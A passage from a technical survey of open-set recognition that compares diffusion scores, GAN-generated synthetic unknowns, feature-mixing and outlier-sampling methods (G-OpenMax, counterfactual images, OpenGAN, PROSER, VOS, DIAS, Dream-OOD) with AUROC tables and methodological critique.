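NODI (Zhou, Zhou and Li, 2024) runs the diffusion process on features from an image classifier or another pretrained encoder. It scales the features of all known images to the same length, adds noise to them and trains a network to predict the noise. At test time, it predicts the noise in the new image's features once for each known class and uses the length of the smallest prediction as the score. NODI thus measures how far the features seem to have moved from the known ones, not how well the model reconstructs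 them.

Zhou and colleagues show that the ideal prediction needs no neural network. For features y and a known class, it is

η(y) = Σ w(x₀) ε(x₀) / Σ w(x₀), with ε(x₀) = (y − √a · x₀) / √(1 − a) and w(x₀) = exp(−‖ε(x₀)‖² / 2)

The sums run over the class's training features x₀, and a is the share a_t at the chosen noise level. Each ε(x₀) is the noise that would have turned x₀ into y, and nearby training features get the most weight. The score is therefore a kind of distance to the training data.

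It matters that the implied noise is computed separately for each class. Suppose two classes have features at 0 and 4 on a line, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and √a is close to 1. For a test feature at 2, the implied noise is 2 from the first class and −2 from the second. These average to 0, which would make the feature look perfectly familiar. Computed separately, each has length 2. This cancellation may explain why NODI did much worse when Zhou and colleagues treated all the known data as one class.

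The experiments used ImageNet as the known data. The near unknowns were photographs from four other collections, and the far unknowns were textures and MNIST digits. The table compares NODI with ViM, which combines features and class scores, and with KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training features.

| Encoder | Near, NODI | Near, ViM | Near, KNN | Far, NODI | Far, ViM | Far, KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
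| ResNet-50 | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.955 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| DeiT | 0.846 | 0.819 | 0.817 | 0.908 | 0.876 | 0.898 |
| BEiT | 0.863 | 0.840 | 0.811 | 0.935 | 0.919 | 0.936 |
| MAE | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.953 | 0.937 | 0.929 |

NODI led on near unknowns with every encoder, but not on far ones. The formula without a trained diffusion network did about as well with the last three encoders and much better on near unknowns with ResNet-50 (0.932 against 0.848). The network seems to be mainly a faster substitute for computing the distance to the training features.

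### Similar photographs and the cost per image

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 comes close to testing only whether a detector recognizes new classes, because their photographs look alike and no class appears in both. Some classes are closely related, though, such as CIFAR-10's trucks and CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. Javid and colleagues compared detectors on this pair and on house numbers and faces, using each dataset in turn as the known data. *EigenScore* (2025), the strongest earlier method in their comparison, uses the denoiser's uncertainty instead of its error. The table gives AUROCs and the computation required for one image on an Nvidia A100 processor.

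| Method | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unknown | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 unknown | Average of 12 pairs | Network runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, Map, Detect | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.771 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| Graham and colleagues | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |

Graham and colleagues' method was close to chance when CIFAR-100 was the known data and CIFAR-10 the unknown, and only a little better when the two were swapped. EigenScore and DUO did much better with CIFAR-10 as the known data, but their scores fell by more than 0.2 with CIFAR-100. Training on 100 classes exposes a generator to a greater variety of objects, so less of the other dataset may differ from what it was trained on.

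This comparison measured the computation for a shortened version of Graham and colleagues' method. At the same speed, the original 5,050 runs would take about 52 seconds per image. Graham and colleagues found that using 25 reconstructions instead of 100 cut the number of runs to 1,225 and lowered the average AUROC by only 0.006. They consider the method suitable for medical images, where a warning can take minutes, but less so for self-driving cars. Denoising from different noise levels can also run in parallel.

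None of these diffusion results comes from a class-split test on photographs. *SphOR* (2025) compares about a dozen open-set methods on the usual class-split tests, but includes no diffusion reconstruction score.

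## How can a GAN supply training examples of unknown classes?

Synthetic unknowns let a developer train a classifier to reject unknown classes instead of setting a threshold on its score. The developer adds an extra class called "unknown" and fills it with generated images. But a GAN trained on the known classes learns to imitate them. To get other images, the developer has to give the generator an input it did not receive in training. G-OpenMax uses a mixture of class labels. Neal and colleagues take the latent code of a real image and change it until a classifier no longer assigns the resulting image to a known class.

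Both methods improved the rejection of unknown digits. On photographs, G-OpenMax brought no clear gain, and Neal and colleagues' method raised AUROC by only about 0.02 over a softmax threshold. These results suggest that the generators can combine strokes in new ways but rarely produce new kinds of objects.

### Mixing class labels

*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues) introduces G-OpenMax, which starts from a conditional GAN. The GAN's generator receives random numbers and a label, a list with a 1 for the wanted class and a 0 for every other class. The random numbers determine properties such as slant and thickness, and the label determines the class. The method has five steps.

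1. Train an ordinary classifier and a conditional GAN on the known classes.
2. Give the generator a mixed label whose entries add up to 1, such as 0.5 for "3", 0.4 for "5" and 0.1 for "2".
3. Treat the class with the largest weight, here "3", as the image's intended class. Run the ordinary classifier on the image and keep the image only if the classifier assigns it to a different class.
4. Train a new classifier on the known images and the kept images, with the kept images as an extra class.
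5. Apply OpenMax's Weibull models to the scores of the new classifier.

OpenMax computes its score for "unknown" only from what it removes from the scores of the known classes, whereas the network in G-OpenMax learns a score for the unknown class directly.

The third step can keep the wrong images. If the mixture in the example produces an ordinary 5, the classifier labels it a 5. Because this differs from the intended "3", the step adds the image to the training set as an unknown, which trains the new classifier to reject ordinary 5s. The step can also discard useful images, such as a shape that resembles no digit but that the classifier labels a 3.

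The mixing formula also favours one class arbitrarily. Ge and colleagues draw every weight except the last from a distribution such as the normal, then set the last so that the weights sum to 1. With six classes and standard normal draws, the first five weights each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so whichever class is last will often dominate the mixture.

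### Shared features

Ge and colleagues assume that unknown classes lie in the same part of image space as the known classes and share features with them. If a system is trained on English or Chinese characters, the unknown classes should be other characters, not colour photographs. Ge and colleagues therefore exclude unknowns drawn from other datasets.

Under this assumption, a new class is a new combination of familiar parts. Ge and colleagues expect blending labels to give better results than blending pixels, because the generator handles the class separately from the other properties of the image. Blending the pixels of two bird photographs doesn't produce a realistic bird of a third species. Blending labels works only if the generator has learned features that the classes share.

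They tested the method on MNIST, with six known digits and up to four unknown ones, and on HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols that includes Latin and Greek letters. From HASYv2 they used 60 known and 35 unknown classes. The GAN had trouble converging on 60 classes, so they trained generators on 20 randomly chosen classes at a time and pooled the images.

On both datasets, G-OpenMax had a higher F-measure than OpenMax. At the best threshold, its accuracy on unknown test images was nearly 10 percentage points higher. It also identified known images more accurately when Ge and colleagues fitted the Weibull models to many training images, which suggests that it wasn't simply rejecting more images of every kind. On MNIST, they also tested the generated images without the Weibull models. This version was competitive with OpenMax and much more stable than plain softmax as they added unknown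 classes, so the generated images helped on their own.

The symbols generated from HASYv2 were poorer than the digits, which Ge and colleagues say hindered training. On ImageNet photographs, they found no obvious improvement over OpenMax. Some mixtures had unrealistic colours and shapes, and others looked like a single class. They suggest that ImageNet's classes vary so much that the generator learns few features common to them. Mixing labels then produces little more than the blend of pixels they had hoped to avoid.

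### Counterfactual images

Neal and colleagues start from a real image and look for the smallest change that takes it out of every known class. They call the result a counterfactual image, after the philosopher David Lewis's account of "if" statements. On that account, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if kangaroos topple over in the tailless situation most like the real one. Here, the real situation is the latent code of a training image, and the condition is that the image belongs to no known class.

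Their model has an encoder E, a generator G and a critic D, which gives each image a number that should be higher for real images than for generated ones. The critic trains to widen this difference, with a penalty that keeps its output from changing too steeply. The encoder and generator together minimise

‖x − G(E(x))‖₁ − D(G(E(x)))

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second rewards images that the critic scores as real. The reconstruction error also helps prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image. Neal and colleagues separately train an ordinary classifier C on the K known classes.

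To make a synthetic unknown, they choose a training image x at random and start at its code E(x). They then change the code z by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps to reduce

‖z − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σᵢ exp Cᵢ(G(z)))

The first term keeps the new image close to the original. In the second term, Cᵢ(G(z)) is the classifier's score for known class i on the generated image. This term is large when any known class has a high score and close to 0 when all the scores are well below 0.

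The 1 inside the logarithm is exp(0), the term for an "unknown" class whose score is fixed at 0. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so Neal and colleagues can append this 0 to the K known scores and reuse the trained classifier's weights. The probability of "unknown" is then 1 / (1 + Σᵢ exp Cᵢ), and the second term is its negative logarithm. "Unknown" is the most probable class whenever every known score is below 0.

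The table works this out for three known classes. The last column gives the highest probability when softmax uses only the known classes.

| Scores for the known classes | Second term | Probability of "unknown" | Highest known-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, −1) | 5.02 | 0.7% | 99% |
| (4, 4, −2) | 4.70 | 0.9% | 50% |
| (1, −4, −5) | 1.32 | 27% | 99% |
| (−2, −2, −3) | 0.28 | 76% | 42% |

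If the search starts from an image with the scores in the first row, the first term is 0 and the total is 5.02. A code at a squared distance of 1.5 that gives the scores in the last row lowers the total to 1.78. A code at a squared distance of 6 might bring the second term down to 0.05, but its total would be 6.05. The search therefore favours images just outside the known classes.

The second row could be the scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 5, which a softmax threshold of 0.6 would wrongly reject. Neal and colleagues' objective gives it a very high probability of being known because the evidence for both digits is strong. This is an advantage over selecting images by low softmax confidence.

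The third row shows a weakness of the search. Its scores are each 4 lower than those in the first row, so the ordinary training loss is the same for both. Training on K classes does not fix the overall level of the scores, but the search relies on that level. It may partly succeed by lowering all the scores together, without making the image any less like a member of its class. The level has a clear meaning only when the new classifier trains on the synthetic unknowns.

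### Results over five class splits

For each experiment, Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 counterfactual images, about as many as MNIST has of each digit. They added these to the training set as the extra class and continued training from the weights of the ordinary classifier. They did not use Weibull models with their own method.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over five random class splits, with standard deviations where the papers report them. CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST were each split into six known and four unknown classes.

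| Test | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | G-OpenMax variant | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 ± 0.038 | 0.695 ± 0.044 | 0.675 ± 0.044 | 0.699 ± 0.038 |
| SVHN | 0.886 ± 0.014 | 0.894 ± 0.013 | 0.896 ± 0.017 | 0.910 ± 0.010 |
| MNIST | 0.978 ± 0.006 | 0.981 ± 0.005 | 0.984 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.004 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.838 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.819 | 0.827 |
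| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.580 | 0.586 |

Counterfactual images had the highest average on every test. On SVHN, the gain of 0.024 over softmax is larger than the standard deviation of either method. On CIFAR-10, the gain of 0.022 is smaller than the variation between splits, and OpenMax achieves most of that gain without generated images. If all the methods ran on the same splits, the per-split differences would be more informative than these averages, but Neal and colleagues do not publish them.

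Their AUROC score also combines two signals, since it is the probability of "unknown" minus the highest probability of any known class. Suppose two images each have a 30% probability of being unknown, but the highest known-class probability is 65% for the first and 25% for the second. Their scores are −0.35 and 0.05, so the second looks more novel only because the classifier is less sure which known class it belongs to. The softmax baseline already uses this kind of uncertainty, and Neal and colleagues say that including it improved their results. The table therefore does not show how well the extra class works by itself.

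Accuracy on the known classes also rose slightly, from 80.1% to 82.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.7% to 95.1% on SVHN. However, Neal and colleagues measured this accuracy with rejection switched off, so it doesn't show how many known images the classifier would have assigned to the extra class. The new classifier also had more training, because it started from the ordinary classifier's weights. A control that continued training without the synthetic images would have shown how much of the gain in accuracy, and perhaps in AUROC, came from the extra training.

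The G-OpenMax column tests a modified version of the original method. Neal and colleagues considered the original's conditional GAN outdated, so they used their own encoder and generator to blend the codes of two real images. They kept a blend if no known class had a probability of 0.5 or more, a rule that would accept the scrawl in the second row of the earlier table. Later comparisons sometimes don't mention this change. For example, *Difficulty-Aware Simulator for Open Set Recognition* (Moon, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the same figures simply as G-OpenMax.

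The variant beat OpenMax on the digit datasets but not on CIFAR-10, where it did no better than softmax. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' finding on ImageNet. Neal and colleagues suggest that a blend of two digits probably resembles another digit, while a blend of two animals may not resemble any real class.

### Can a generator reach a class it has never seen?

Moon and colleagues point out that a perfectly trained GAN would produce only images of the known classes, which would be useless as unknowns. They therefore change their GAN's training so that the generator also takes the classifier's predictions into account. G-OpenMax and counterfactual images depend on codes and labels that were not used to train the generator, so the training loss does not specify what the generator should produce from them.

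Generators sometimes produce new classes. Ge and colleagues trained on the digits 2 to 7 and were surprised to see images like an 8 and a 9, which they describe as variants of a 3 and a 4. Such images are easy to produce from known digits, since closing the loops of a 3 makes an 8. But they show only selected examples and don't report how often such images appeared. Jang (2021), in *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns*, also reports realistic unknown digits and letters from a generator trained on MNIST, using a method that encourages variety among the generated images.

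In *Out-of-Class Novelty Generation*, Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçi (2017) held out entire classes and searched many types of generative model for ones that could produce something outside the training distribution. Some architectures and settings did, so this ability depends on the developer's choices.

Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018), in *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, trained 187 autoencoders on MNIST to measure how far this ability extends. They tested them on new digits and on handwritten mathematical symbols from 343 classes, and counted an image as within a model's range if its reconstruction differed from it by less than a fixed amount.

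No model reconstructed only the digits. The first model to reconstruct 99.5% of the digits also reconstructed about 30% of the symbols. The first to exclude 95% of the symbols reconstructed only about 60% of the digits. The model with the best compromise reconstructed 95% of the digits and about 10% of the symbols. A separate classifier still recognised most of the reconstructed symbols as symbols, so the models had not just turned them into digits.

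This result is bad for reconstruction methods and good for synthetic unknowns, because a detector based on reconstruction error needs a model that cannot represent unknown classes, while a generator of unknowns needs one that can. Even so, about 70% of the symbols lay outside the range of the model that covered nearly all the digits. Kégl and colleagues could not apply their test to GANs, because there is no direct way to check whether a GAN can produce a given image. The percentages also depend on how much error they allowed.

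Even if an unseen class has a code, the search must still find it. Neal and colleagues' search starts at a known image and is designed to stay nearby. It could turn a 3 into an 8 if the 8 lies close by and the classifier gives it low scores. For a new class further away, the first term would be too large.

The evidence for photographs is weaker. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) describes generated unknowns as often low in quality, far from realistic and less effective on complex datasets. Unrealistic images can still help in training, since a classifier could learn a useful boundary from shapes that match no real object. But if the synthetic unknowns are recognisably artificial, the classifier may learn to reject images by signs of generation that real unknowns do not have.

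### The classifier that chooses its own unknowns

Neal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no perfect way to decide whether a generated image belongs to an unknown class. They use the ordinary classifier as an approximation, although the method is supposed to correct that classifier's mistakes on unknown classes.

Suppose the generator can draw a 7, which is an unknown class, and the classifier gives it the scores (5, 0, −1), with the 5 for "1". The second term is 5.02, so the search moves away from this 7 as if it were a good example of a 1. The 7s that most need correcting are therefore the least likely to become training examples. The search ends instead at images that already have low scores for every class, which the classifier would have been unsure about anyway.

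G-OpenMax's cruder rule can keep such an image. If a mixture weighted most heavily toward "4" produces the 7 and the classifier labels it a 1, the labels disagree and the 7 becomes a synthetic unknown. The rule would also keep a realistic 1 from that mixture, so it captures some of the classifier's confident mistakes but also mislabels good images as unknown.

Neal and colleagues would reply that the synthetic unknowns need not cover the unknown classes. If the new classifier learns to reject images just outside the known classes, it may also reject everything farther out. This works for the 7 only if it lies beyond the synthetic images in the new classifier's feature space. If the 7 lies among the 1s, no boundary around the 1s will exclude it.

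Moon and colleagues found some support for this concern. They compared generated and known images using a CIFAR-10 classifier trained only on known classes, and concluded that the classifier could tell them apart without much difficulty. They attribute this to the GAN's training, which teaches the generator to fool the discriminator rather than to make images that are hard for the classifier.

They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with and without images from their modified GAN, in four tests that differed in the proportion of unknown classes. The GAN images raised AUROC by 0.014, 0.007, 0.004 and 0.038. Moon and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for this experiment, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

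### Drone radio signals

The shared-features assumption seems more plausible for radio signals from drones, since different drones transmit similar kinds of signal. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted G-OpenMax to these signals in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*. They used recordings of 24 types of drone and flight controller plus background noise, and treated 20 of these 25 classes as known and five as unknown. They converted each 3-millisecond recording into an image of signal strength by time and frequency.

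Their GAN generates each signal for a single known class rather than mixing labels, and they keep the signals that the trained classifier assigns to a different class. The synthetic unknowns are therefore signals that the GAN generated poorly or that the classifier got wrong. A better GAN would presumably yield fewer of them.

Gao and colleagues' main change is to freeze the layers that extract features and retrain only the final layer, whereas G-OpenMax retrains the whole network. They argue that retraining the whole network lets it learn features that separate generated signals from real ones. The synthetic unknowns then form their own cluster, far from the real unknowns.

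The table compares the three versions on the same network.

| Version | Known recordings correctly identified | Unknown recordings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMax, no synthetic unknowns | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| G-OpenMax, whole network retrained | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| Synthetic unknowns, only the final layer retrained | 95.1% | 96.1% |

The GAN step slightly reduced rejection of unknown classes when the whole network could change. With frozen features, it raised rejection by about two percentage points and barely affected the known classes. The published percentages imply 250 test recordings for each unknown type, so the gain is 28 more recordings rejected out of 1,250.

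Plots of the features support Gao and colleagues' explanation. The generated signals overlapped almost completely with the real unknowns when the features were frozen, but formed a separate group after full retraining. All the results come from one choice of unknown classes, with no measure of variation between runs. Gao and colleagues also chose a setting of the Weibull fit by balancing known and unknown accuracy on validation data, which seems to require examples of unknowns.

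Gao and colleagues gained far more by removing, before training, the parts of each recording that were too weak to contain a signal. With the GAN step unchanged, this raised the share of unknown recordings rejected from 65.0% to 96.1%.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, put generated images into the known classes instead of an extra class. They simulated radar echoes from drones and birds, then added 1,000 images per known class from a conditional GAN to 300 originals. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 84.6% to 78.0%, and AUROC stayed below chance, at 0.452 before and 0.455 after.

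Kulhandjian and Aslanyan explain that the GAN's loss does not require properties such as the number of rotors to match the label. Images that don't match their labels resemble the ones G-OpenMax selects, and using them under their intended labels hurt the classifier. A second GAN, conditioned on the physical properties of the rotors, raised accuracy on known classes to 91.1%, but adding noise and shifting the images reached 91.0% without a generator. The AUROC with the second GAN was still only 0.557, so a generator that could vary the rotors did little to help the classifier reject new drones.

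## Should synthetic unknowns be images or features, and how close to the known classes?

A classifier reduces each image to a few hundred features before it computes class scores. A developer can therefore generate synthetic unknowns as feature vectors instead of images, which are harder to generate well. Synthetic features have mostly worked better than images from GANs. Images from a large text-to-image model have worked better than synthetic features on some unknowns and worse on others.

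Synthetic unknowns tend to help most when they lie close to the known classes, but if they lie too close, the classifier learns to reject known images.

### OpenGAN: the discriminator as detector

G-OpenMax and counterfactual images use a GAN only to make training examples. Kong and Ramanan (2021), in *OpenGAN*, keep the GAN's discriminator and use it as the detector. (An unrelated 2020 method for image synthesis is also called OpenGAN.)

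They start from an ordinary classifier trained on the known classes and take the features in the layer before its class scores, 512 numbers per image. The generator G turns 64 random numbers z into a fake feature vector. The discriminator D estimates the probability D(x) that a vector x comes from a known class. The two networks train on

max_D min_G E_known[log D(x)] + λ_o · E_outlier[log(1 − D(x))] + λ_G · E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

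The first term trains D to recognise known features. The λ_o term trains it to reject real outliers, if the developer has any, and the λ_G term trains it to reject fakes. G is trained to produce fakes that D accepts as known. Kong and Ramanan call the version without real outliers (λ_o = 0) OpenGAN-0.

If the generator were perfect, the discriminator could not distinguish fakes from known features. Kong and Ramanan therefore save the discriminator at many points in training and keep the one that best separates known images from a validation set of real outliers. The table gives AUROCs on class-split tests.

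| Dataset | Softmax threshold | OpenGAN-0 on pixels | OpenGAN-0 on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.757 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.795 | 0.907 |

These scores are probably too high. Kong and Ramanan both selected models and reported the class-split AUROCs on validation sets, so they seem to have chosen each discriminator using the same unknown classes they tested it on. AUROC rises and falls during training in their plots, so the choice of checkpoint matters a lot. A developer without real outliers could not choose the checkpoint this way. The discriminator's accuracy at spotting fakes did not correlate with its accuracy on unknown classes, and the fakes were much easier to spot.

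Kong and Ramanan also point out that many images from the pixel version show known digits and so are not unknowns. The discriminator still gives these images a low probability of being known, so it presumably responds to signs that an image was generated, not to its class. Its probabilities are poorly calibrated, so a cut-off of 0.5 does not separate known from unknown images.

They repeated the comparison with BiGAN, a type of GAN that can also reconstruct its input. On SVHN, its reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.822 on pixels and 0.976 on features, while its discriminator had 0.880 and 0.993. Switching from pixels to features helped more than replacing reconstruction error with the discriminator.

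### Unknown objects in street scenes

Kong and Ramanan's experiment on Cityscapes is a harder test because known and unknown objects appear in the same photographs, so a detector can't rely on differences between cameras or collections. Cityscapes contains photographs taken from a car, with a label for each pixel. Researchers normally train on 19 classes and ignore the other pixels, which show objects such as strollers and bridges. Kong and Ramanan treated those pixels as unknowns.

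OpenGAN-0 had an AUROC of 0.709 when it generated features from a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each pixel, but only 0.549 when it generated image patches. Both versions did worse than a plain softmax threshold, at 0.721, although OpenGAN-0 had a large lead in the class-split tests.

To see what the generated features represented, Kong and Ramanan found the most similar real feature in the training photographs for each one and displayed the patch around it. Some patches showed bridges or the backs of traffic signs, which belong to none of the 19 classes. The pixel version mostly reproduced the colours and tone of the streets. The feature generator evidently produced features resembling some unknown objects, but it covered too few of these objects to make a good detector.

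### Mixing the features of two classes

A developer can also make synthetic features without a generator. Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, introduce PROSER, which mixes the hidden features of two training images from different classes:

h̃ = λ · h(x_i) + (1 − λ) · h(x_j)

Here h(x) is the output of a middle layer, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. For features (4, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) with λ = 0.5, the mixture is (2, 1, 2). The remaining layers process the mixture, and the network learns to label it "unknown". Training takes about as long as for an ordinary classifier.

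PROSER gives the classifier an extra "unknown" score and minimises

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + β · ℓ(f(x) without y, unknown) + γ · ℓ(f(x̃), unknown)

where ℓ is cross-entropy, f(x) is the list of scores for a real image of class y, and f(x̃) is the list for a mixture. The β term ignores the score of the correct class and asks for "unknown" to beat all the others. For a real 3, the network should therefore rank "3" first and "unknown" next. An unknown 7 belongs to none of the known classes, so "unknown" should come first.

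Zhou and colleagues tested the mixtures and the β term on CIFAR-100, with 15 known classes. Training with either one alone gave a higher F1 than an ordinary network, and using both gave the highest. They plot the scores but don't list them.

With 15 unknown classes and λ usually drawn near 0.5, mixing hidden features gave an F1 of 70.7%, compared with 64.1% for mixing images. When λ was usually near 0 or 1, so that most mixtures closely resembled one of the two originals, the scores were 63.0% for features and 62.3% for images.

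Zhou and colleagues explain that a mixture of two images may resemble a third known class, which the network then learns to reject. Mixing hidden features reduces this risk but may not remove it. For example, features halfway between those of a 3 and a 5 could also be those of a badly written 3.

PROSER's reported AUROC was 0.891 on CIFAR-10 and 0.953 on CIFAR+50. Moon and colleagues reran it with the same network and class splits as their own method and got 0.801 and 0.881. As with C2AE, the size of the gain depends heavily on whose measurements one uses.

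### Sampling the edge of each class

PROSER places its unknowns between classes. VOS, which Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced, places them around each class. It treats the features of class k as a Gaussian with mean μ_k and a covariance Σ that all classes share. It then samples from this Gaussian and keeps only vectors v with a density below a small value ε:

v ~ N(μ_k, Σ), with p(v) < ε

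Du and colleagues draw 10,000 vectors per class and keep the least likely one as an outlier. With 512 features, this outlier lies about 25 standard deviations from the class mean, only slightly farther than a typical sample, which lies about 23 away.

VOS then trains the classifier to separate real features from these outliers by their energy:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp f_k(x)

This is low when any known class has a high score. Scores of (5, 0, −1) give an energy of −5.0, and scores of (−2, −2, −3) give 1.1. A small network φ converts the energy into a probability of being known, p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp φ(E(x))). The loss is

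L = L_task − β · (E_known[log p(x)] + E_v[log(1 − p(v))])

where L_task is the ordinary training loss. Neal and colleagues' search for counterfactual images uses nearly the same sum of exponentials, but VOS trains the classifier to control it.

Du and colleagues tested VOS mainly on object detection, where a network finds and classifies each object in a photograph. The known classes were the 20 in the PASCAL VOC dataset, such as cars and dogs, and the unknowns were other objects from the COCO dataset. The table compares sources of outliers.

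| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score of an ordinary detector) | 0.837 |
| GAN images | 0.837 |
| Mixtures of known images (better of two settings) | 0.640 |
| Known features with random noise added | 0.680 |
| Background regions of the photographs (best of three variants) | 0.773 |
| Random Gaussian noise as features | 0.860 |
| VOS | 0.887 |
| Real images from another collection (OpenImages) | 0.902 |

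Outliers too similar to the known objects did more harm than good. Du and colleagues give this as the reason for the poor result with background regions, and it probably applies to the noisy copies of known features too. Using pure noise as outliers, which contains no information about the known classes, gave almost half of VOS's gain over the ordinary detector, so part of the benefit comes from having any outliers that do not overlap with the known classes.

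Du and colleagues also tested a different loss, putting the VOS outliers in an extra class as PROSER does with its mixtures. The AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.853, and accuracy at detecting known objects dropped slightly. They suggest that the extra class makes it harder to classify the known classes.

### Fakes of graded difficulty

After finding that their GAN's images were fairly easy to recognise, Moon and colleagues built a method called DIAS that also uses harder and easier fakes. It relies on a second network, the Copycat, which has the same layers as the classifier. The Copycat learns to classify the known images and, in its earlier layers, to imitate the classifier's features:

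L_copy = cross-entropy + Σ_j ‖F_copy^j − F_classifier^j‖₁

F^j stands for the features after the j-th group of layers. The imitation is never exact, so when the Copycat processes an image of a 3, it produces slightly distorted features of a 3, which serve as hard fakes. The Copycat's last group of layers has no imitation loss and produces features that the classifier finds unfamiliar, which serve as easy fakes. The GAN images have medium difficulty.

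The classifier learns to assign equal probability to every known class for easy fakes and GAN images. For a hard fake, the target is halfway between certainty in the original class and equal probabilities. With six known classes, a distorted 3 should get about 58% for "3" and 8% for each of the other five.

The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-100, averaged over four tests with different proportions of unknown classes.

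| Fakes used in training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.750 |
| Easy | 0.755 |
| GAN images | 0.766 |
| Hard | 0.783 |
| All three | 0.795 |

Hard fakes helped most on average, but GAN images did slightly better (0.811 against 0.809) in the test with the highest proportion of unknown classes.

The hard fakes come from known images, so they are not really examples of unknown classes. Performance dropped sharply when Moon and colleagues trained the classifier to treat them as fully unknown. The gain from hard fakes may therefore come from making the classifier less certain about known images in general. Moon and colleagues didn't test this by softening the labels of the real images instead. DIAS also raised accuracy on the known classes, from 93.4% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.3% to 70.0% on TinyImageNet, so part of its advantage may come from a better classifier.

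The targets also provide a threshold for rejection. Because the classifier learns to give hard fakes a highest probability of about 58%, Moon and colleagues reject any image whose highest probability is more than 5 percentage points below that level. On CIFAR-10, this threshold gave the same F1 (0.809) as the best one found by searching. On MNIST, it gave 0.953, compared with 0.970 for the best threshold.

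Their target of equal probabilities for GAN images follows ARPL+CS, a 2021 method that learns a "reciprocal point" for each known class to represent everything outside that class. Training pushes a class's images away from its reciprocal point, which leaves the centre of the feature space for unknowns. A GAN generates "confusing samples" that the discriminator classifies as real but that lie near the reciprocal points, and the classifier learns to give them equal probabilities for all known classes.

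On the same CIFAR-10 class splits, ARPL+CS had an AUROC of 0.819 and DIAS had 0.850. An earlier version of reciprocal points, without generated images, scored 0.784. The 0.035 difference between ARPL+CS and this earlier version does not isolate the effect of the confusing samples, because ARPL also changed other parts of the method and the scores varied by almost 0.03 between splits.

### Images from a text-to-image model

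G-OpenMax, DIAS and ARPL+CS train their GANs on only the known classes. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model trained on 5 billion captioned images from the web. Its method, Dream-OOD, has four steps.

1. Train an image encoder so that the features of each known image point in the same direction as Stable Diffusion's text embedding of its class name, the vector that represents the name inside the model.
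2. Pick training images at the edge of the known data, meaning those far from their k-th nearest neighbour in feature space. Add random noise to their features several times and keep the result farthest from the known data.
3. Put this vector in the prompt in place of the class name, and let Stable Diffusion generate an image from it.
4. Train the classifier with an energy-based loss like that of VOS, using 1,000 generated images per known class.

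The variance of the noise in step 2 controls how far the synthetic images are from the known classes. As Du and colleagues increased it, the images for "jellyfish" gradually stopped looking like jellyfish. A moderate variance gave the best detection. At 0.2, the highest variance they tried, the images were too different from the known classes for the classifier to learn a tight boundary.

The table compares Dream-OOD with an ordinary classifier's energy score and with NPOS, which selects outliers in much the same way but trains on the feature vectors directly. The known classes were 100 ImageNet classes or all of CIFAR-100.

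| Known | Unknown | No synthetic unknowns | NPOS, features | Dream-OOD, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist species | 0.948 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet-100 | Places | 0.908 | 0.835 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet-100 | SUN scenes | 0.917 | 0.880 | 0.933 |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 0.805 | 0.981 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.709 | 0.978 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | Places | 0.760 | 0.713 | 0.799 |
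| CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 0.784 | 0.824 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN scenes | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.789 | 0.924 | 0.888 |

Generated images were better for unknown species and scenes, while synthetic features were better for textures and house numbers. This fits the idea that Stable Diffusion supplies realistic photographs of objects and places, which help most when the unknowns are similar photographs. Dream-OOD's average gain over the ordinary classifier was 0.026 with ImageNet-100, compared with 0.131 with CIFAR-100.

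The 0.997 on iSUN may be partly due to resizing. Stable Diffusion's images, like photographs from most other collections, have to be shrunk to CIFAR's size, so the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of resizing as well as unfamiliar content.

### Does the generator already know the unknown classes?

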